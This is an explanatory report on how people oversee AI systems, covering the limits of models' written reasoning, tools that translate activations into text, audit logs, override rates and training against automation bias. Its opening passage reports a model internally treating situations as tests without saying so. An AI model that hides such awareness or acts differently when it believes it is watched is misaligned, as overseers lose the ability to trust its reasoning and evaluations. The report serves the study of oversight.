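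More recent work has found omissions by examining models' internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, its internal activity indicated that it took the situation to be a test, although it had not written this anywhere. Someone who read only its visible reasoning could have mistaken its behaviour during a test for ordinary behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that written reasoning may reveal fewer problems as more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

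Visible reasoning is therefore much more useful for spotting possible problems than for ruling them out. If the lender's model writes that it could not read a payslip and will assume a salary of €2,900, the officer should check the salary. The officer learns very little from reasoning that looks careful and mentions no difficulty. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, bases monitoring on a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. It also cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

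### Translating internal activity into text

A language model represents its current state as long lists of numbers called activations. These carry information that may never appear in the model's written reasoning, but a person cannot read them directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to translate them into ordinary text.

It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model being examined. The first receives activations and writes a description of them. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

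This gives the descriptions a connection to the model's internal state that the model's own stated reasons may lack, but it does not guarantee that the descriptions are true. The training does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions, and a description could probably contain a false detail as long as the rest allowed a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they used other methods to corroborate the cases they reported from the Claude audit. An overseer would need similar corroboration, because a language model also writes the descriptions.

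Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less emphasis on fully explaining how its models work and more on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving practical, and Anthropic already uses them in monitors for its working systems. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, described a similar move towards practical problems by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

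Few operators could use these tools today, because the tools need access to a model's activations. A provider has that access, but a lender that rents the model over the internet usually does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for some openly available models, so an organisation that runs one of those models could try the method. They tested it on auditing models for hidden problems, which is closer to the work of a provider or supervisor than to reviewing one loan application.

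The translations might show that the model treated a salary as a guess when its summary presented it as a fact. That would be a good reason to look again, but a loan officer usually wants to know what the applicant earns, and would still have to open the payslip to find out.

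## What does a supervisor need to see across many cases?

A loan officer who opens the payslip can correct one summary. The officer's supervisor needs to know how often the model misreads payslips, whether it is getting worse and whether officers are checking its work. The supervisor can't learn this from the reasons given for single outputs, even faithful ones, because each describes only one case.

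Suppose new scanners cause the head-scan tool to miss 6% of bleeds instead of 3%. A radiologist who reads ten scans with bleeds a month would see the tool miss one about every seven weeks instead of every three months, and could easily attribute the change to bad luck. A supervisor with records of 1,000 bleeds from several hospitals would see about 60 misses instead of 30.

Unequal error rates are also hard to see case by case. Suppose the tool is wrong on 500 of 10,000 scans, or 5%. If 1,000 of those scans are of patients who have had earlier surgery, and the tool is wrong on 140 of them, its error rate is 14% for that group and 4% for everyone else. The hospital can discover this only if its records show who has had surgery and each group has enough patients. In a group of 20, one error moves the rate by five percentage points.

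### Who needs which records

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer check single outputs before they cause harm, people in the systemic layer look for patterns over weeks or months, and people in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. For head scans, the layers look roughly like this:

| Layer | Who oversees | What they need to see | What they can do |
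|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologist | The scan, the tool's output and its known limits | Override the output, ask for a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Error rates over time and by group, clusters of overrides, audited samples | Restrict or suspend the tool, change the protocol, have the model retrained |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Approved uses, audit trails, incident reports, patients' claims | Demand corrections, withdraw approval |

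Another of their examples, a system that scores recorded job interviews, shows how the layers depend on each other. Poor audio leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager who notices a garbled transcript can ignore that applicant's score. A technician can see whether scores are falling for a whole group, and a compliance officer can judge whether the pattern is unfair. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down who did what, they also noticed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

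All three layers need a statement of the system's intended use and limits, which EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to supply. Without one, a supervisor cannot tell whether a run of errors comes from a new fault or from using the tool on patients it was never meant for.

The systemic and compliance layers also need logs that link each output to its input, the model version and the person's decision. Without the version, nobody can check whether errors rose after an update. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) advises public bodies to write such requirements into their contracts, including access for auditors. A hospital that asks for these logs only after buying the tool may have to accept whatever the vendor records.

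### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Override rates are easy to calculate from such logs, but two reviewers with the same rate can get very different results. Suppose two radiologists, Anna and Ben, each review 10,000 scans on which the tool makes 500 errors, and each overrides 500 outputs:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 500 | 500 |
| Tool's errors caught | 400 | 25 |
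| Correct outputs overturned | 100 | 475 |
| Errors left after review | 500 − 400 + 100 = 200 | 500 − 25 + 475 = 950 |

Anna removes more than half of the errors, while Ben nearly doubles them. Ben does no better than someone who overrides 500 scans at random. Overriding 5% of the scans this way would, on average, catch 25 of the 500 errors and overturn 475 of the 9,500 correct outputs.

To tell Anna and Ben apart, the hospital has to find out the right answer for a sample of their scans. If senior radiologists re-read 50 overrides from each, they would find that about 40 of Anna's were justified but only two or three of Ben's.

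The auditors should also re-read some scans where the reviewer accepted the tool's answer. A third radiologist who overrode only ten outputs, all correctly, would look perfect in an audit of overrides but would have missed 490 errors. In a random sample of 200 accepted outputs, they would expect to find about two errors for Anna and ten each for Ben and the third radiologist.

The auditors should ideally not know what the tool or the reviewer concluded, because either could sway them. Their own reading may also be wrong, so a follow-up scan is better evidence where one exists. (A later section covers another method, which is to place known errors among the cases.)

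The override rate still has some uses. A reviewer who never overrides anything has caught no errors, and a sudden jump in overrides across a department may be an early sign of drift. In both cases, the supervisor would have to look at the scans to find out why.

### Judges who overrode an algorithm

Real reviewers can resemble Anna and Ben. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override the recommendation.

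Judging these overrides is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges released some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. The outcomes of those cases help to show what detained defendants would have done. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from these differences between judges to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge, so they did not count a judge as less accurate just for being more lenient.

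The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the study covered only 62 judges, so this group is about six people. The poor average result fits the earlier research that Green reviewed.

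The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court administrator with a complete log of overrides and risk scores could not have told the two groups of judges apart without data on outcomes. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

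A lender that knows only whether its own borrowers repaid has the same problem as the court. It could make a similar comparison by assigning applications to loan officers at random.

### How an outsider can reconstruct a decision

Courts and regulators can use the same records to investigate a single case. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes English administrative law as its model. Under that law, public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, and courts generally examine how a body reached a decision rather than whether it was right. An official must, for instance, consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A court can check much of this for an AI system without understanding how the model works, by looking at which factors its designers chose, what data they trained it on and what data went into the decision.

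Cobbe and colleagues want records of every stage, from the decision to buy or build a system to later audits. They argue that organisations often fail to keep such records because they do not foresee that anyone will need them.

Suppose a patient is harmed after the head-scan tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed. The investigators might find the following:

- The provider's instructions warn that the tool is less accurate after surgery.
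- The patient's notes show an operation two years earlier.
- The hospital's protocol requires a second reader for such patients.
- The log gives the model version, a bleed probability of 8% and the time at which the radiologist accepted the result, 40 seconds after opening the scan.
- The log contains no second reading.

The investigators can run the same version of the tool on the stored scan to check that it gave 8%. They can then ask the radiologist why the reading was so short and the hospital who should have arranged the second reader. They still would not know why the network missed the bleed, but they would know enough to question the people involved about their own conduct, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

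*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes testing such records by whether someone with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see how far it can be relied on, work it out again and challenge it. In one made-up case, a system flags a change to a clinical trial under a rule that applies only once the trial has started. The record includes the rule, the date of the change and the trial's later start date, so a reader can see that the system misapplied the rule.

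The record must also be true, and nobody can confirm that from the record alone. Brandes wrote a false version of another record, changing a dissenting vote to agreement, and it passed every automatic check. To catch such a change, an investigator would have to compare the record with a log that the decision-maker did not write.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows how this comparison could work. In a made-up example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. Its policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of each email with an attachment through a separate authorisation server. The agent, that server and the mail gateway each keep their own log:

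- For one email, the server recorded a person's approval four seconds before the gateway delivered it, and the recipient and attachment match in all three logs. The email complied with the policy.
- For another, the agent logged that a user had clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy and the firm's claim is false.
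- For a third, the agent's log names no approval and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Nobody can tell whether the email complied.

If the auditors had only the agent's log, they could not show that it was complete. Digital signatures can reveal whether somebody altered an entry, but not whether the agent failed to record an action. Even three matching logs do not show whether the person who approved an email understood it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

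### When record-keeping changes the work

More records do not necessarily mean more accountability. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations reshape work to document it, and that people then adapt to the records. It gives the example of employers who track office attendance by badge swipes. Some staff swiped in, stayed briefly and left, so Amazon began counting only visits of at least two hours. A hospital that set a target for overrides could expect something similar, since Ben could meet the target without reading a scan.

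Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered records in bulk to meet their targets and changed them back after the audit.

The records also largely served the organisations themselves. Nearly three quarters of respondents said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 47% said it used them to monitor or improve staff performance. Only 31% mentioned legal or regulatory compliance. Some respondents said employees became depressed or less focused, and one described an "Orwellian feeling".

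The survey relied on what respondents had noticed at work. They all came from a single website for paid research, and most had no more than five years' experience. The survey is good evidence that these effects occur, but weak evidence of how common they are.

Some of the problems have partial remedies. Audited outcomes are harder to manipulate than activity figures. Ben can pad his override count, but he would find it much harder to fake a patient's follow-up scan result. To guard against people altering records before an audit, a hospital could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, since any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint. This would not expose an entry that was false from the start, so auditors also need a log from another source.

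Keeping fewer records can also help. Cobbe and colleagues oppose logging everything because it invades privacy and can make the important facts hard to find. They would keep only relevant and proportionate records, in a form that reviewers can understand.

Surveillance of staff is harder to avoid, because an audit that identifies Ben is itself surveillance. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of accountability records to monitor workers. A hospital could re-read a sample of scans instead of tracking every click, and use the results to retrain radiologists rather than to set their pay. But if Ben did not improve, the hospital would need to be able to take him off the work.

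None of this ensures that the records help the people affected. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict content, and to file them in a public database. Brandes used a language model to classify 25 filed statements, one from each of 25 platforms, and then checked the classifications. In 18 of the statements, the text did not explain why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the field for the facts. Brandes concludes that requiring platforms to fill in a field does not ensure that they explain their decisions.

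None of the 25 statements explained how to challenge the decision. The database has no field for that information. The law requires platforms to include it in the notice they send to the user, but Brandes did not examine those notices. A hospital could make the same mistake by keeping good logs for its auditors and never telling patients that the logs exist. It could instead give patients the log entry for their own scan on request, along with the name of someone who can look into a complaint.

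## Does training make people better at overseeing AI?

If an audit shows that Ben overrides the head-scan tool no better than chance, the hospital will probably send him on a course. Whether this helps may depend on what the course contains, because "training" can refer to quite different things:

- **General AI literacy** covers how AI systems work and how they tend to fail. Ben might learn that a confident answer can be wrong.
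- **Instruction in failure patterns** covers the weaknesses of one system. Ben would learn that this tool makes more errors on patients who have had surgery.
- **Practice with errors** lets people work on cases where the system is sometimes wrong, then tells them what they missed.

A course can combine teaching about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

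Like a test of explanations, a test of training needs some wrong AI outputs and a comparison group of similar people who haven't had the training. Ideally, researchers assign the training at random. A recent trial in Pakistan gave trained physicians wrong outputs but had no untrained group.

### Trained physicians with faulty advice

Qazi and colleagues ran the trial between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

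Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use their normal reference sources and could choose to read recommendations from ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which version each participant had received. They assessed the diagnoses each participant had considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

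| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the second group were correct. If that group did as well as the first on those three cases, it would have scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the first group's average. This estimate is rough because the errors may also have made physicians wary of correct recommendations.

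Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice. A physician who spotted and ignored a bad recommendation would still have had to solve the case alone, and might have scored lower than someone with a correct answer to work from. Without a group that had no AI, the trial can't separate the harm of being misled from the loss of useful help.

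### Why the trial does not test the training

The researchers randomised the errors, not the training. All 44 physicians had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done on the same cases. Suppose they would also have scored 84.9% with error-free recommendations. The results would then fit any of these invented scores for untrained physicians with the faulty set:

| Untrained physicians' score | Loss caused by the errors | Effect of the training |
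|---|---|---|
| 61.7% | 23.2 points | Halved the loss |
| 73.3% | 11.6 points | None |
| 79.1% | 5.8 points | Doubled the loss |

The last row is plausible, because a course that teaches people to get better answers from a chatbot might also lead them to trust it more. A proper test would need four groups, with both trained and untrained physicians split between correct and faulty recommendations. Still, the trial suggests that a hospital can't assume 20 hours of general training will protect its staff from wrong advice.

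In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong advice from colleagues also misleads physicians, and that blanket scepticism about AI is the wrong aim. The trial cannot show that AI is worse than a mistaken colleague, because no physician in it received the same errors from a person. A hospital would still want to know that AI can mislead its staff, especially because one faulty model can give bad advice to every physician who uses it.

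Their point about scepticism is stronger. The radiologist in the first section had a tool that was right on 900 of 1,000 scans. A course that led the radiologist to reject one more correct answer in every 20 would add 45 errors. It would have to help the radiologist catch 45 more of the tool's 100 errors to offset them. The Pakistani trial would not have shown this problem clearly, because half of the recommendations in the faulty set were wrong, and scepticism helps much more often at that rate.

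### Comparing trials in Pakistan and the United States

The same team ran a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, between December 2024 and May 2025. It enrolled 60 physicians in Pakistan, and 58 completed it. All had taken an AI course. Half could then use GPT-4o as well as conventional resources, and they did much better than the other half.

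An earlier American trial had found no significant benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, and the trial did not include an AI course. It is tempting to conclude that training made the difference:

| | Pakistan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI course | Everyone | Not part of the trial |
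| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Time for up to six cases | 75 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Score with conventional resources | 42.6% (mean) | 74% (median) |
| Score with the model as well | 71.4% (mean) | 76% (median) |
| Adjusted difference | 27.5 points | 2 points (not significant) |

Physicians with access to a model reached similar scores in both countries. The gain from access was more than 25 points larger in Pakistan because physicians without the model scored much lower there, which left more room for improvement. The difference between the two gains is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of training.

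Among physicians without a model, the trained ones in Pakistan scored about 31 points below the untrained ones in the United States. That gap more likely reflects differences in the cases, the physicians' medical education or their working conditions than harm from the AI course, although the same reasoning would imply that the course caused it. Any of these differences could also explain why the model helped more in Pakistan.

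The Pakistani researchers nonetheless conclude that their companion trial shows a critical need for AI education. LUMS, the university in Lahore where they work, also calls training in evaluating AI output essential. They may be right, but the trial tested the effect of access to a model, not the effect of training, because all the participants had taken the course.

Experience with language models may have helped physicians in the American trial. Those who already used the models more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while those who used them less often scored half a point lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and physicians had chosen how often to use the technology.

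In both trials, the model alone outscored physicians who used it, by 11.5 points in the Pakistan trial. But LUMS reports that physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi says these involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed. So trained physicians sometimes improved on the model, but they also failed to use much of its good advice. A course that taught only suspicion could lead them to use even less of it.

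*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a third trial, which tested giving trained physicians extra help as they made decisions. The 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 for six cases, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers based the ratings on the average from three language models of different families.

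Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher. Because everyone had training, the result shows the effect of the cues, not of the training. It also shows that trained physicians still had room to improve. The effect might be smaller in practice, because the researchers had inserted the errors, and other models may detect inserted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

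### A warning compared with experience of failure

Some older experiments come closer to testing training itself. They also separate telling people that a system can fail from letting them see it fail, although courses often combine the two.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs. They also had to record readings and respond to signals, so checking took attention away from those tasks.

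All the students first practised finding faults without the aid. The researchers then introduced the aid, warned everyone that it could fail, and told them to cross-check it. Half of the students practised with an aid that worked perfectly. The other half practised with one that missed two of ten faults, and after each 20-minute session an experimenter told them how well they had detected faults.

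In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing one. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis:

| Error in the test | Students who only had the warning | Students who had also met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

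The warning alone did little to prepare people for the first missed fault. Those who had experienced missed faults in training checked the gauges more often while the aid was silent, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. The percentages are imprecise because the analysis included only 23 students, but the difference in the first row is too large to dismiss as chance.

The gap had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, probably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. The practice mainly helped people learn this lesson before the test instead of during it. That could matter a lot in a hospital, where a radiologist would otherwise learn it from the first missed bleed, at the risk of harm to a patient.

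The lesson also didn't carry over to other kinds of error. Students who had learned that the aid could miss faults were no more careful about its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Similarly, a radiologist who practises on scans where the AI missed a bleed may read scans it labels "no bleed" more carefully without getting any better at questioning its false alarms.

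The researchers did not measure whether the practice made students reject correct diagnoses. They see the narrowness as partly a good sign, because it suggests that people adjusted their trust to each function of the aid instead of distrusting the whole aid.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a newer version of the simulation with 88 students, all of whom had passed a test of finding faults by hand. Half received a wrong diagnosis from the aid early in the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had not seen it fail before. The early failure happened during the work rather than in a course, but it had the kind of effect that practice with errors aims for.

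The effect of seeing the aid fail also seems to have lasted through a two-hour session. Students who had seen it fail early on checked 97% of the relevant readings before accepting its correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others. The difference didn't shrink over the session, although the first group's trust in the aid partly recovered. The session was too short to tell whether the effect would last through months of routine work.

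Students who checked the evidence did not always notice what it showed. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to refute it, but four of those five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. A course that taught Ben to open every image would not necessarily help him recognise a bleed.

Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which found that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This does not mean that training has no effect. In both spacecraft experiments, which Manzey also worked on, experience of failure greatly reduced some errors but did not eliminate them, which is consistent with the review if "prevented" means stopped altogether. The review also found that both experts and beginners show the bias, so there was little reason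 to expect any course to remove it.

Even general instruction may have some effect. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, describes a flight-simulation study in which participants who were taught about automation bias and urged to verify the system's output did better than the control group. This is more encouraging than the spacecraft result, but the two are not directly comparable. Everyone in the spacecraft experiment was warned, so it shows that experience adds something to a warning, but it doesn't show that a warning is useless.

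### Teaching people what the model has learned

Training can also teach people the patterns a model has found, to help them do the task better themselves. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested this with people trying to spot fake hotel reviews. They wrote tutorials based on a simple model that was right about 86% of the time. Some participants read a list of rules, for instance that genuine reviews say more about the room and its location. Others judged ten example reviews and then saw the right answer, the model's prediction and the words that had influenced it most. One group received both kinds of tutorial.

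In the first experiment, 480 online participants took one of five tutorials or received no training, then judged 20 reviews without help from the model. Those who took a tutorial got about 60% right. This was better than with no training, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the five tutorials. In a later experiment, participants saw highlighted words while they worked. Those who had taken a tutorial did significantly better than those who had not, but still got only about 70% right.

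This is useful evidence because Lai and colleagues randomly assigned people to training. But it measures how well people judge reviews, not how well they catch the model's mistakes. In the two experiments described here, participants never saw the model's predictions for the reviews they were judging. The model had also been right about all ten examples in the tutorial, so people could learn which cues it used but not what its errors looked like. Ben could complete a similar course, become better at reading scans and still not know when to distrust the tool.

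Some participants memorised patterns without understanding them. The model associated the word "Chicago" with fake reviews, probably because people who had never stayed at a hotel there tended to mention the city instead of specific places. In a small interview study, one student simply repeated that "Chicago is deceptive". That rule could fail on a genuine review that compares a New York hotel with one in Chicago. The student would need to know why the word mattered in order to see that the rule no longer applied.

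Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which tutorial worked best. About 90% of people whose tutorial had both rules and examples called it useful, but the group did not do significantly better than people with no training. Ten randomly chosen examples improved accuracy significantly, although fewer people found them useful. An organisation that judges its AI course by feedback forms could easily keep a less effective one.

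### Teaching people where the system fails

Another approach is to tell people which cases a system tends to get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues first did this with selected examples, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021). For *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), they used software to find groups of cases where people or the AI did better and to describe those groups in words, then taught users the descriptions.

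According to *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), teaching people about AI errors made them more accurate when they classified images with an AI's help, but not when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

Stringham and colleagues suggest two reasons for the second result. The software may have described the model's weaknesses badly. In their tests on sets of questions where the model's weak spots were known, its descriptions matched them only moderately well. Accuracy may also have been the wrong measure, because someone can recognise that a model is unreliable on a law question without knowing the answer. They therefore repeated the study, asking people only whether they would use the AI for each question, not to answer it themselves.

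Twenty participants judged 20 questions, learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, then judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was large, but it concealed some sharp declines:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
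| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Each figure is probably based on only one or two questions, so the exact numbers mean little. The researchers think people got worse on some subjects because they applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the question. This is like a radiologist distrusting the tool for any patient with a scar, when only brain surgery affected its accuracy.

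The result of 18 out of 20 is weaker evidence for teaching than it seems. The study had no untaught group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because the researchers struggled to find online participants who took the task seriously. Participants without a graduate-level background in computer science improved more, which suggests teaching may be most useful for people who know least about the technology.

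The benefit of any lesson about failure patterns is also limited. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of right ones among cases that fit the pattern.

In the earlier example of 10,000 head scans, the tool made 500 errors, and 140 of them were on the 1,000 patients who had had surgery. The coverage of "earlier surgery" is 140 ÷ 500, or 28%, and its error ratio is 140 ÷ 860, or about 0.16. Even if radiologists remembered the lesson and caught every error on these patients, the other 360 errors would remain. Radiologists would also have to recheck 860 correct outputs to find the 140 wrong ones. The lesson is probably still worthwhile because a missed bleed is so dangerous, but it can't replace careful reading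 of the other scans.

Better systems may have fewer error patterns that training can teach. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one in three wrong. They found five types for GPT-3.5, accounting for 38% of its errors, but only one for GPT-4o, a later and more capable model, accounting for 11%. The drop is partly due to the fixed threshold, because a model that makes fewer errors overall has fewer types of problem that reach it. Still, most of GPT-4o's errors fell outside any pattern a teacher could identify by that standard. A list of weaknesses can also go out of date whenever the provider updates the model.

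### Does professional experience protect people?

If courses have limited effects, an organisation might prefer to rely on experienced staff. The best evidence for this comes from Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, mentioned in the first section. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by level of experience.

The 27 radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

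| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still gave the wrong one more often than not. Moderate experience made little difference, so a hospital could not assume that a few years in the job would be enough.

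The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. If the tool were right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 77% for the least experienced radiologists and 80% for the most experienced. A supervisor who looked only at overall accuracy could miss most of the difference in how well the groups resisted bad advice.

The exact percentages may not apply to everyday practice. The product was a simulation, and 30% of its suggestions in the main part were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave radiologists a reason to trust it, unlike the early failure in the spacecraft experiment. As in Qazi's trial, the figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so the drop combines the effect of being misled with the loss of a helpful suggestion.

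Experience is not the same as training either. Highly experienced radiologists differ from beginners in ways that no short course could reproduce, and they learned to read mammograms rather than to oversee AI. The study is better evidence for assigning difficult oversight to senior people than for any particular course.

Some experts have resisted bad AI advice better than laypeople. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment on diagnosis. A language model's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the model gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale.

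That seems to conflict with the mammography results, but the tasks were different. Experts may reject a wrong diagnosis when they already have a firm view of their own, but be much more likely to accept one when the case is ambiguous. This would fit Vaccaro and colleagues' suspicion that people who are good at a task are better at judging advice about it. If so, senior radiologists would be most likely to accept the tool's errors on the scans they find hardest to read, and a hospital that tested them only on clear cases would overestimate how many errors they catch.

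## How should overseers be trained, and how can an organisation tell whether it worked?

A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch more of the head-scan tool's errors has to decide what to teach them, then check whether they catch more after the training. It also has to prepare the people they work with, because a radiologist who finds a fault at night needs a supervisor who can suspend the tool and a manager who has planned for working without it.

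### What each role needs to learn

| Role | What they need to be able to do | A question to test them with |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (radiologist) | Read scans unaided, recognise the tool's typical errors, override it and report faults | Which of these outputs are wrong? |
| Supervisor (senior radiologist) | Tell a real rise in errors from bad luck, and restrict or suspend the tool | Has the tool got worse since the last update? |
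| Manager | Budget for the time that checking takes, and respond when somebody stops the tool | The tool has been off since midnight. Who reads the scans? |
| Buyer | Put information, logs and testing into the contract | What must the provider tell us before it changes the model? |

Operators need the most detailed course. According to the EDPS, it should cover examples of the system's failures, how to respond to the most common ones and how to take back control of a decision. Operators also need to know which mistakes matter most. A customer is inconvenienced if a bank wrongly blocks a payment, but a patient may die if a clinic misses a breast cancer. When a judgement has no objectively right answer, such as a moderator's decision on whether a comment is abusive, the organisation has to supply criteria.

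In its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) suggests ways to test this knowledge. Reviewers should be able to say which inputs matter most, how the output would change if one of them changed, which groups the system flags more often and how often the system is wrong. Radiologists would also need to know how to read the tool's explanations, such as that a scan with no highlighted region may still show a bleed.

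The draft also advises trainers not to present the algorithm as better than people. This is sensible if nobody has compared the two, but some systems are right more often than their reviewers, and reviewers who don't know this may overrule them too often. A hospital could show radiologists the tool's error rate beside their own.

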